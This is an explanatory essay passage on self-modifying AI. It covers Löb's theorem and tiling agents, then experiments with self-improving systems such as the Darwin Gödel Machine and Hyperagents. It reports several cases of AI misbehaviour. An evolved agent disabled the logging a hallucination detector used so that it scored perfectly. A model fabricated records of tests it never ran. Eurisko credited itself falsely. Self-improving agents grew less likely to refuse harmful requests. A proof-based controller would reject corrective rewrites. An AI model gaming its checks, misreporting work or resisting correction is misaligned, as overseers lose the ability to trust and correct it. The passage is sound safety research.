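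One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms shows how much depends on that function. It adds 3 to the total reward whenever two bits of memory, which only outside input can change, both equal 1. The programmers may intend these bits to report a job well done, but the reward depends only on the bits. If the machine can prove that tampering with the sensor will make both bits equal 1 more often, it has proved that tampering is useful. Schmidhuber also describes an environment where the best strategy is to press a lever forever, and a short proof leads the machine to stop preparing and start pressing. He meant this to show that useful proofs can be easy to find, but it also resembles Yudkowsky's AI with a reward button.

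### Löb's theorem

The target theorem covers everything that follows from a rewrite, including later rewrites. If the new program will also change itself based on proofs, the old one has to show that those proofs will lead to good results. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this problem in the 2013 paper "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build successors that share its important properties, so the same design repeats like tiles on a floor.

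Take an agent that reasons in a formal system T and has a goal G. It performs an action b only if T proves "b → G", meaning that if it does b, the goal will be achieved. It is thinking about building a successor that follows the same rule in the same system. The agent can't list everything the successor will do, since a successor is most useful if it thinks of things its builder didn't. But it can reason as follows:

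- The successor will do b only if T proves b → G.
- If T proves b → G, then b → G is true.
- So whatever the successor does will achieve G.

The second line is the problem. It assumes that T is sound, meaning that whatever T proves is true, and the agent has to prove this within T. The German mathematician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why it can't. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the sentence in T's own language which states that T proves φ. For any system with ordinary arithmetic and a computable list of axioms, Löb's theorem is

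if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ. If it could prove this conditional for every sentence, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and so it would prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own soundness.

The proof of the theorem relies on three facts about provability. If T proves something, then T also proves that it has a proof. T can prove that if an implication and its first half both have proofs, so does its second half. And T can prove □φ → □□φ. The argument is then short:

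1. Gödel's method gives a sentence ψ that is equivalent, within T, to "□ψ → φ".
2. Suppose □ψ. Since ψ amounts to □ψ → φ, that implication has a proof too, so □□ψ → □φ. But □ψ also gives □□ψ, and hence □φ. T has now proved □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. So T proves □ψ → φ.
4. This is just what ψ states, so T proves ψ, and therefore also proves □ψ.
5. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, T proves φ.

The difficulty extends beyond systems that write formal proofs. Economists and computer scientists use logics of knowledge and belief to model rational agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of the standard ones satisfy the same three conditions and become inconsistent once they can also express sentences like ψ. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this.

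### Three generations

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. Given a system T0, let T1 be T0 plus the axioms □0φ → φ for every sentence φ, where □0 means "T0 proves". These axioms state that T0 is sound. Similarly, let T2 be T1 plus the same axioms about T1. Suppose three generations of AI run a reactor, and the goal G is to keep it below 500 degrees.

| Generation | Reasons in | Can trust a successor that reasons in |
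|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | T2 | T1 or T0 |
| Parent | T1 | T0 |
| Child | T0 | neither T0 nor anything stronger |

The child opens a valve only if T0 proves that opening it will keep the reactor below 500 degrees. The parent does not know which valves the child will open, but for each valve, T1 includes an axiom stating that if T0 proves this, it is true. The parent can therefore prove "build the child → G", and builds it. The grandparent can prove in T2 that T1 is sound, so it can approve the parent without knowing what the child will look like. But when the child designs a better version of itself that would also reason in T0, it needs to prove that T0 is sound, and Löb's theorem prevents this. The child can still run the reactor, but it can't improve the part of itself that decides what to do unless it can foresee every decision of the new version.

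This is the Löbian obstacle. An agent that begins with T_n can rewrite its reasoning n times before it runs out of systems. Designers could begin with n equal to a billion, since they can state the axioms for T_1,000,000,000 compactly. They could also use a system T_ω that proves every T_n sound. Its successor could use T_n for any n, but could then rewrite its reasoning only n more times.

It is debatable how much this matters in practice. One sentence that T1 can prove but T0 can't is "T0 is consistent", which a reactor controller has little use for. A long enough countdown might outlast any real AI. But no generation can ever trust its equal, or recover strength that an ancestor gave up. It would also be odd to conclude that a machine should reason a little less powerfully every time it becomes more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took this as a sign that nobody yet understood how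 an ideal agent should reason about itself.

### Proofs of limited length and a symbolic countdown

Real machines can only write proofs of finite length, so if a successor considers only proofs of up to k symbols, its parent could in principle check them all to confirm that none leads to a bad action. This is impractical even for short proofs, because with fifty different symbols and a limit of a hundred, there are about 10^170 strings to check. The parent would also be doing all of its successor's reasoning in advance.

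A short general argument that covers all these proofs runs into Löb's theorem again. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, following a 2019 result by Andrew Critch. Let φ[k] be a sentence about a number k. Suppose the system can prove, for all k above some threshold, that φ[k] is true if it has a proof of length at most k. Then, for all large enough k, the system can prove φ[k] within length k. This is useful in game theory because two programs can end up cooperating if each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate. It also means that limiting the length of proofs is not an easy way around Löb's theorem for an AI trying to establish that it can trust its successor.

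Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a trick called parametric polymorphism that lets every generation use the same system. They add a symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that nobody specifies, and for every sentence φ(κ) an axiom:

if κ > 0 and the system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

In the reactor example, let φ(κ) mean that the reactor stays below 500 degrees for the next κ days. Each AI acts only if it can prove φ(κ). A parent that will hand over control tomorrow can use the axiom to show that its successor will keep the reactor safe for κ − 1 days. Adding today gives the κ days that the parent has to prove. The successor can use the same argument about its own successor.

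People reasoning outside the system can see that the new axioms are harmless. If κ is 0, the axioms require nothing, so everything the system proves is true for κ = 0. This makes the axioms true for κ = 1, along with everything that follows from them. The same step leads from 1 to 2, and so on. The reactor will therefore be safe every day, as long as the other axioms are true, but no generation of the AI can prove this. Each generation can prove safety only for κ days, so the method suits goals that designers can divide into finite periods.

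Trusting itself without such a limit could make an agent useless. In what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox, an agent has to press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or prove that a later version will, so it can safely wait until tomorrow. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button. With the symbol κ, the agent would have to prove that some version will press the button within κ days. Since κ might be 0, waiting is no longer safe.

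### Almost knowing one's own mind

Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues showed that a system can assign consistent probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities, if it is never perfectly sure of their exact values. Their principle is that for any numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

A sentence L can state that its own probability is less than 0.5. If P(L) were below 0.5, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to L, which makes P(L) equal to 1. If P(L) were above 0.5, the system would assign probability 1 to L being false, which makes P(L) equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(L) must be exactly 0.5. The system then assigns probability 1 to P(L) being within a billionth of 0.5, or within any other margin, but it can't do the same for P(L) being exactly 0.5.

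In exchange, the agent has to tolerate this uncertainty whenever it reasons about itself, and the 2013 result proved only that such probabilities exist, without giving a program for computing them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls probabilistic reflection a partial way around the obstacle. For self-improving language models, the paper replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. That may be reasonable, but it again raises the question of how small the remaining risk is and how often the system takes it.

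### Trusting a mind one cannot predict

MIRI researchers called the general problem Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who noted how hard it is to write about characters smarter than their author. An AI that improves itself is usually less capable than its successor, so it can't predict what the successor will do. It has to base its trust on general facts about how the successor reasons. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) treat this as a test for any theory of self-modification. A result that requires the earlier agent to foresee each later choice is of little use for understanding how a real AI could trust a more capable version of itself.

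Reflective oracles fail this test. They are imaginary devices that give an agent the output of any computation, including the agent's own. In *seeking collaborators*, a 2024 research agenda, Abram Demski explains that they let researchers describe agents that form beliefs about themselves and similar agents. But he compares them to a kind of prophecy that doesn't seem feasible in our universe, and it is easy to trust another agent if you can see everything it will do.

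Logical induction is more realistic in this respect. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed it in 2016 as a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has had time to prove or refute. It works like a betting market in which simple programs trade claims, and the price of a claim is its probability. The prices must be set so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. A trader could make such profits if the market regularly overpriced some recognizable kind of claim.

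Such a market learns to rely on its own future prices. If a claim is uncertain today, the market's probability for it, given that tomorrow's price will be above 0.9, will be at least about 0.9. This holds even when the reason for tomorrow's high price is still unknown. If the market's future prices were predictably too high, a trader could profit by betting against them.

Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this form of trust, because it doesn't involve certainty that the market is right. But the guarantee only holds in the long run, with no known date by which the market will be trustworthy about a particular kind of question, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The market's trust in its future beliefs also doesn't prove that it will keep its goals. Demski reports a limited tiling result for decisions based on logical induction, but expects this line of research to apply mainly when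 the AI's values are completely fixed.

### Tiling after 2024

In his agenda, Demski describes tiling as perhaps the best-motivated approach to the theory of AI safety, and says he knows of nobody else from the earlier effort who still works on it. A reply below the agenda, apparently also his, says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because trying to prove a safety property for every action seems worse than studying agents that maximize expected value.

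Such agents can have a simple reason to trust their successors. Suppose an agent must choose between two valves and thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. It has a 50 percent chance of success if it decides now, and a 100 percent chance if it leaves the choice to a later version that has the same goal and will know which valve is right. In general, an agent can't expect to do worse by leaving a choice to another agent with the same goal, the same initial beliefs and more information, as long as that other agent chooses correctly.

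Demski and colleagues looked for conditions under which this reasoning leads an agent not to modify itself. Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. One version of UDT chooses a complete policy for all situations at once. If the agent's success depends only on its outward behavior, it can never gain by modifying itself, because it could have chosen a policy with the same behavior and no modification. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes a single decision at the start and so never has to trust a later self.

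Another version of UDT chooses each action separately, and sometimes fails to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its other choice is red, then red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It may therefore choose red twice, and would do better if it could modify itself to plan both choices together. The paper proves that an agent of this type has no wish to modify itself, on the assumption that such problems never arise. It acknowledges that the agent then trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". The paper then replaces this assumption with narrower ones, and describes all of its results as mathematical sketches.

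These results concern an agent's motives, while Yudkowsky originally worried about unintended damage. The 2025 model assumes that modifications always work as intended, so it leaves out the possibility that an agent with no desire to change its goals could still do so by accident.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an anonymous manuscript, claims to remove another idealized assumption, that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Its agent learns through logical induction, and the most it expects to gain by modifying itself shrinks to zero on average over time. Even if the proof is right, a limit on the average doesn't rule out individual mistakes, and one mistake can be permanent. An agent that made a bad modification at step 10, step 100, step 1,000 and so on would make only nine bad modifications in its first billion steps. The average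 would approach zero, but the first mistake might already have replaced the agent's goal.

Some work on the logical version continues. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) studies a toy problem in which a program accepts only successors that it can prove safe. The program can't prove that it is safe itself, but a small change to its rule restores its trust. Demski has moved closer to what AI companies do. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile from a training program for AI safety researchers, he now uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent progress in AI, and asks when one should trust the other. He wrote in 2024 that tiling theorems were still far from giving practical advice that wasn't obvious.

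### What a proof leaves out

Even without the Löbian obstacle, people would struggle to state the theorems they want an AI to prove. For some small neural networks, engineers can prove that changing every pixel of a particular picture by up to 1 percent won't change the network's answer. They can't prove that a network recognizes every person, because nobody has a formula for exactly which arrangements of pixels show a person. It is harder still to prove that a rewrite won't make an AI more willing to harm people, because that willingness depends on billions of numbers set during training, and harm is no easier to define than a picture of a person. Largely because of these difficulties, later self-rewriting systems that kept Schmidhuber's name for the idea, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, replaced his proofs with tests.

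The kind of seed AI Yudkowsky describes might avoid some of this difficulty, since people would design it to have explicit goals and code that it can understand. He objects to systems that nobody understands partly because they rule out proof. But developers have had much more success with learned systems than with transparent ones, so there may be no systems to which a method that works only for transparent code can be applied.

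A proof also covers only the world its axioms describe. An AI might prove that its new controller never sends the command to open a valve above 500 degrees, but the valve could still open above that temperature because of rust, a faulty thermometer, or an operator who opens it by hand. The Gödel machine can treat the contents of its memory as facts, but it needs axioms about sensors and the environment to draw conclusions about anything outside. MATS reports Demski's view that nobody can prove absolute safety without assumptions, and that researchers should instead keep track of their assumptions and argue rigorously from them to the conclusion. This is a good defense of proof as a discipline, because someone who has to write down "the thermometer is accurate to within two degrees" is more likely to check it.

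The most serious problem is that proof would preserve a mistaken goal just as reliably as a good one. It may also make the mistake harder to correct. Suppose the designers realize that the reactor's controller should have protected the workers as well as controlling the temperature, and they offer it a rewrite that does both. The controller will accept the rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite better serves its present goal, which ignores the workers. Usually the rewrite will not. Evolutionary search and ordinary training can at least change a bad goal by accident, and people can select the result. The designers of a proof-based AI have to build it from the beginning to accept correction. Yudkowsky's fixed question from 2004 was an attempt to do this, but it requires the designers to get the question right.

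### One risk in place of many

The advantage of proof is that people make these mistakes only once, unless new rewrites keep requiring new axioms, whereas rewrites that merely pass a test may each carry a fresh risk. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that something the proofs all rely on is wrong, and that any such error is fatal. An AI that rewrites itself without proof would be equally safe at the following risks per rewrite, if the risks are independent:

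| Number of rewrites | Risk per rewrite equal to a one-time risk of 10 percent |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 9.5 million |
| 1 billion | about 1 in 9.5 billion |

Careful testing might well be safer than a proof based on doubtful axioms if the AI rewrites itself only a thousand times. The case for proof is much stronger with a billion rewrites, because the risk per rewrite would have to be so small that it is hard to see how anyone could measure it. Relying on one set of axioms is also a one-time risk, so people can spend years looking for errors in them before they turn the AI on, which they can't do for each of a billion rewrites.

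Developers might also prove something less ambitious than that a goal stays intact, such as that no rewrite can alter the memory that holds the acceptance gate, much as Lenat's team walled off part of Eurisko. This proof would be about code, so it wouldn't need a definition of harm. One commenter on Demski's agenda suggested something similar, keeping a top level of the learning algorithm fixed while the AI beneath it became very powerful. No version of the AI would then have to prove that a new gate was sound, because the gate would never change. Demski apparently replied that people don't know how to rule out agents with their own views about self-improvement arising inside a learning system. Walling off the gate would stop such an agent from rewriting it, but the agent could still learn which rewrites the gate accepts.

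## What have systems that rewrite themselves done?

Eurisko, whose developers had to wall off part of its code, is still the best-known early attempt at a program that improves its own methods. Lenat built it because his earlier program AM had stopped producing new ideas. AM explored elementary mathematics by applying a few hundred rules of thumb to concepts such as sets and numbers. It got as far as prime numbers, but its rules never changed and became less useful as the concepts grew more complex.

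Eurisko stored rules in the same form as concepts, so that one rule could work on another. Each rule had entries for when it applied, what it did and how much it was worth. The program ran in a loop:

1. It took the most promising task from a list, such as finding a special case of some concept or rule.
2. It ran the rules that fit the task. These could create concepts, alter other rules or add new tasks.
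3. It tried out the results, for instance in a simulated game.
4. It raised the worth of rules that had led to something valuable, which made them more likely to run again.

The rule that added its own name to other rules' discoveries exploited the last step. Lenat also described a rule for deleting every rule the program had written, on the grounds that they were all bad. Eurisko had written that rule too, and happened to delete it among the first, which stopped the deletions.

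Eurisko's greatest success was in the science-fiction game *Traveller*, in a tournament where players design a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits. It simulated thousands of battles and revised its designs after each. In 1981 it arrived at a large fleet of slow, heavily armored ships, which other players thought ridiculous until it won the national championship. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a fleet that sank its own damaged ships so they would not slow the others. Lenat then agreed to stop competing. He had closely directed the program's evolution, looking through its results every morning and throwing out the bad ideas, and he gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win.

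Eurisko eventually stalled too. Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown argued in 1984 that AM had done well because its concepts were very short programs in a language suited to mathematics, so a small random change often produced another meaningful concept. Small changes to longer rules usually produced nonsense. Lenat decided Eurisko needed far more general knowledge and began entering common-sense facts by hand, a plan Yudkowsky later criticized.

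Yudkowsky thought Eurisko stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. Suppose each improvement makes k others possible on average. If k is less than 1, ten initial improvements lead to a total of

10 × (1 + k + k² + …) = 10/(1 − k)

which is 50 if k is 0.8. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky worried that someone might get past that point without knowing how to control the result. When a contributor to the forum LessWrong proposed rebuilding Eurisko in 2009, he replied that he was glad Lenat had never published the code, because this was a road to AGI but not to Friendly AI. Nothing Lenat reported suggests that Eurisko was close to that point, though almost all the evidence about the program comes from Lenat.

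### The Darwin Gödel Machine

About forty years after Eurisko, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) described a program that rewrites its own code to become better at programming. The program uses a language model instead of Lenat's rules, and tests instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required. The researchers gave up on proof because nobody can prove that, for example, a new search tool will help a language model rather than confuse it.

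The program starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and some surrounding code. The code gives the model its instructions and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. New agents then come about as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second language model reads the records of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
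3. The parent makes the change in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it passes that stage.
5. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

This is a very lenient acceptance gate. A low score doesn't exclude an agent, but makes it less likely to become a parent. If agent i solves a share a_i of its tasks and already has n_i working children, its weight is

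w_i = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a_i − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n_i)

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. Suppose the archive contains three agents:

| Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

The agent with the second-best score is the most likely parent here, because the system has already tried four variations on the best one. Even the worst agent has some chance of being chosen. Two ancestors of the most successful agent in the main experiment had scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded that lineage.

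The main experiment ran for 80 iterations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. Each iteration produced one new agent, and the whole run took about two weeks. The share of problems that the best agent solved rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, performance rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used for selection and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so some of the gain on the 50 tasks was probably luck or specialization, which selection on a small test favors.

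The successful changes were ordinary engineering. The agents became able to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best, and take account of what they had already tried.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with a component missing, to see what produced the gains:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
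| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive mattered most, because without it a bad change handicapped every later agent and the system made almost no progress. When an agent that never improved made the changes, the system gained 19 points on SWE-bench instead of 30, so self-improvement in the strict sense, where better agents make better changes, accounted for the other 11. That estimate is rough because results vary between runs. Three runs on Polyglot, for example, averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

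Only 51.3 percent of the new agents in the SWE-bench experiment could still edit code, so almost half of the rewrites caused serious damage. This hardly mattered, because broken agents did no harm and a simple test could identify them. The experiment therefore shows that selection can tolerate a very high rate of damage if the damage is obvious and harmless, whereas Yudkowsky's argument was about damage that might be hard to detect and harmful.

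The agents could rewrite their tools, instructions and ways of working, but not the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the benchmark. The underlying language model was not trained further, though people could replace it in the finished agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19 percent of a 200-task set from SWE-bench and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. But on Polyglot, the evolved code raised the same model's score by only about one point, so some of the improvements probably made up for weaknesses of a particular model.

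The researchers ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes and kept a record of every agent's ancestry. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior in the agents. That is reassuring about these experiments, but they included only 80 rewrites. Even if the rewrites were independent and reviewers would have recognized every harmful change, finding none rules out only risks above about 3.7 percent per rewrite, at 95 percent confidence. Much smaller risks add up over a long series of rewrites. The benchmarks measured only programming, so an agent could have become more willing to help with a harmful request without its score changing.

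### The disabled detector

In a smaller experiment with the same system, when the language model had a lot of text to process, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result instead of using the tool. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, a company that worked on the project, describes a case where the model produced a false record of tests it had never run. The record became part of the text the model worked from, and the model later treated its changes as having passed the tests.

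Zhang and colleagues tested whether the system could fix this problem itself. They wrote a detector that checked the agents' logs for invented tool use, and scored agents from 0 to 2 on how well they avoided it. The run lasted 150 iterations, with only three programming tasks per agent. One agent legitimately reached 1.67, after its ancestors had improved their logging and tried several ways of removing the false output. Another still invented tool use but scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its lineage, because it had removed the logging that the detector relied on, despite an instruction to leave it alone.

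The researchers hid the detector's code from the agents, which made similar cheating less common but did not prevent it. They caught this case because they could inspect the change that produced the perfect score. Inspection was easy with one suspicious agent, but would be much harder with thousands of agents whose code had grown complicated.

This result can be explained without assuming that the agent wanted to deceive anyone. A language model proposed a change to the logging, the change happened to stop the detector from working, and the score made it look like a success. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to pass his test in much the same way, but they could change only their own behavior when tested, while the coding agent could edit part of the system that measured it. The edit damaged a safeguard, and the experiment gives no sign that any goal changed.

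### Agents that learned to be less careful

The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments did not measure whether agents remained safe in other respects, but Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) did so for a range of existing self-improving systems in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They sorted the systems by what changes: the model's parameters, its memory, its tools, or its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows in a task). They coined "misevolution" for self-improvement that has unintended harmful effects.

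To study changes to the model itself, they mainly used Absolute-Zero, in which a language model invents programming problems, solves them and trains on the results. All the versions they tested gave fewer safe answers after this training, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. They also ran the training themselves for 200 steps, testing the model every ten steps, and its safety declined gradually throughout. Another system, SEAgent, operates a computer and trains on tasks related to its recent failures. After training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on links to fraudulent websites it had previously avoided.

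Memory made a coding agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests, even though its model stayed the same. The agent initially refused 99.4 percent of requests to write harmful code. It then worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. With these notes available, it refused 54.4 percent of the harmful requests, and the share it successfully carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

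In a second memory experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of the agent's past actions and how users had rated them. With these histories, leading models often did whatever had earned good ratings, even against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent told a patient who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply. Without the histories, none of the models gave an unsafe response. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so the experiment shows that memory can make an agent unsafe, but not how often it does.

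They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent built up its own memory. The agent behaved well through round 50, so a test at that point would have found nothing wrong. Somewhere between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating, and after that it began offering refunds freely. The formula (1 − p)^n assumes a steady risk, but here a single misleading experience affected all the decisions that followed.

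The workflow experiment used a system that searches for better ways to organize calls to a language model. After 20 rounds of optimization for programming tasks, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. In the new workflow, which looked harmless, the model answered three times and a further step picked the best answer. That step tended to pick detailed answers, and a complete piece of harmful code is more detailed than a refusal or a harmless imitation.

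Two experiments tested how safely agents make and adopt tools. In the first, with 25 test cases, agents could write a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it in a task where security mattered. On average across eight models, 65.5 percent of the second tasks ended in unsafe behavior. In the second experiment, agents had to decide whether to adopt public software in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The best of six models refused only 7.28 percent of the time. These results show that language models were careless with code, which is a good reason not to let them collect tools unsupervised. But neither experiment compared agents before and after self-improvement, so the results don't show that the agents had become any worse.

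Simple remedies helped to very different degrees:

| What changed | Remedy | Measure | Without remedy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Extra safety training | Safe answers | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | A note that memories are for reference only | Refusals | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | An instruction to consider safety when choosing | Refusals | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Tools | An instruction to check software first | Refusals, best model | 7.28% | 69.0% |

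None of the remedies for the first three restored safety to its original level. But people can completely restore the old behavior after a change to memory by deleting the notes, or after a change to workflow by going back to the old sequence of steps. Changes to a model's parameters are harder to undo selectively, and restoring an earlier copy also erases what the model has learned since.

In most of these cases, caution probably declined because the scores didn't reward it. It could have been lost gradually through random changes, or faster if refusing got in the way of completing tasks. The steady decline during Absolute-Zero's training fits either explanation, because random changes also usually weaken a carefully trained habit.

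### Letting agents edit more of the loop

Several other systems appeared alongside or after the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists SWE-bench results for others, including a rise from 17 to 53 percent for the Self-Improving Coding Agent and a score of 78.3 percent for a system from 2026. The systems used different language models and different selections of SWE-bench tasks, so these figures don't show which method of self-improvement is best.

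The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how people's code chooses the next parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper that counts Schmidhuber among its authors, found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Their system judges an agent by its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

estimate for an agent = tests passed by its clade / tests taken by its clade

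Suppose an agent passes 5 of 10 tests, and its two children pass 3 and 2. Together they pass 10 of 30, so the agent's estimate is 33 percent. Another agent passes 4 of 10, but its children pass 6 and 7. Its estimate is 17/30, or 57 percent, so the system is more likely to build on this second agent. In the experiments, this estimate correlated at 0.78 with long-term improvement on SWE-bench Verified, while the measures that earlier systems used reached at most 0.44.

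The best agent solved 56.67 percent of a 60-task subset, and the search took less than half the computing time of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Two earlier systems reached 50 and 53.33 percent in the same comparison, so the lead over the better one was only two tasks. When the researchers moved an evolved agent to a stronger language model and a related benchmark, it matched the best verified human-designed agents.

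Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true value of every clade could do what a Gödel machine does. The theorem does not restore the Gödel machine's guarantees. It assumes that only the final agent's score matters and that every test can be repeated in a reset environment, whereas Schmidhuber's machine had only one run, in which mistakes might be permanent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also has to estimate each clade's value from past results, and it searches for lines of descent that will score well, regardless of the agents' goals.

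In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a procedure written by people decides what an agent should improve next, and the agents cannot change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes into one program, and lets the agents rewrite all of it. The initial instruction is just to modify any part of the code.

Hyperagents were no better at programming than the older Darwin Gödel Machine. Over five runs, their median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent. In other fields, they learned to predict whether conferences would accept research papers, with 71 percent accuracy, and to write reward functions for training a simulated robot, while the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of zero on both tasks. After people adapted its procedure to these tasks by hand, it did nearly as well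 as hyperagents, and the difference was not statistically significant. The agents' own rewriting therefore replaced some human engineering.

The researchers then tested whether the agents had become better at improving things in general. They took the part that proposes changes from agents trained on papers and robots, froze it, and used it to develop a grader for solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 iterations, the grader scored 0.63, while the original version of the part had produced nothing useful. But with 200 iterations and freedom to rewrite everything, the original agents reached 0.61 and the experienced ones 0.64, which is not a significant difference. Experience helped the agents improve sooner but did not significantly raise their final score. The starting agents scored zero partly because their answers were in the wrong format, so learning the format accounts for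 some of the early gains.

Some hyperagents wrote themselves a permanent memory and a program for tracking their scores. In one entry, an agent noted that the latest version was accepting 94 percent of papers and that its accuracy had fallen to 52 percent. It attributed the problem to an overcorrection in the previous version and wrote new instructions with clearer reasons for rejection. The agent noticed the damage from its self-modification and tried to repair it because the damage had lowered its score. Shao and colleagues found that this kind of memory can also make an agent less cautious, which would not have shown up in these scores.

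Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the language model, the rule for choosing parents and the tests fixed in the main experiments, partly for safety. In a preliminary experiment, they let agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. They ran the agents in isolated containers without general access to the internet, limited their resources and published the logs. They also kept the final test tasks away from the agents, but acknowledge that this does not stop an agent from gaming the tasks used for selection. They warn that such systems might one day change faster than people can check them, and say that their results do not demonstrate self-accelerating improvement.

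### Comparison with the 2004 description

Yudkowsky's 2004 entry described a coherent system built around probabilistic self-modification with no invariant optimization target. All these systems are probabilistic in his sense, because none has to show that a rewrite preserves a goal before adopting it. Most adopt a change because it seems to work.

It is less obvious that they lack an invariant target, because people kept the benchmark fixed in nearly all of them. But a benchmark is a score that people apply from outside, as in directed evolution, not a goal that the AI passes on. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors contain no such goal for a rewrite to preserve, so they fit the description as a method of building things.

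They fit it much less well as examples of what he feared, as a comparison of what could change makes clear:

| System | What it could change | What it could not change | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Concepts, rules and their worth, at first all its code | Later, a small protected core | False credit, rules that deleted other rules |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tools, instructions, workflow | Language model, choice of parents, tests | Broken agents, one disabled detector |
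| Hyperagents | Also how it proposes changes | Language model, choice of parents, tests | Changes that lowered scores |
| Agents with evolving memory or workflow | Notes or sequence of steps | Language model | Fewer refusals, misplaced habits |
| Self-training models | The model's parameters | The training procedure | Fewer refusals, less caution |

The Darwin Gödel Machine could change its language model's instructions and tools, but not the model's parameters, which presumably contain any goals it has. Its experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about whether self-modification damages goals, though they are good evidence that it can damage safeguards. The same is true of experiments on agents that change only their memory or workflow.

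Self-training models that lose caution come closest to showing a change in goals. A model that no longer refuses to help with a crime may give less weight to preventing harm, or it may only have lost a habit of refusing certain requests. Shao and colleagues measured behavior, which can't distinguish between these explanations. The change is bad in practice either way, but only a change of goals would give a more capable system a reason to resist repair.

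Eurisko is the closest match in another respect, because its rules could affect the worth ratings by which the program judged them, but it was much too weak for this to be dangerous. No published experiment in this group has a capable model that both retrains itself and can affect how it is judged, though Zhang and colleagues name retraining as a direction for future work on the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also suggest giving such a system a part that it cannot modify and that can stop the rest, similar to Eurisko's protected core.

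## Can statistical tests take the place of proofs?

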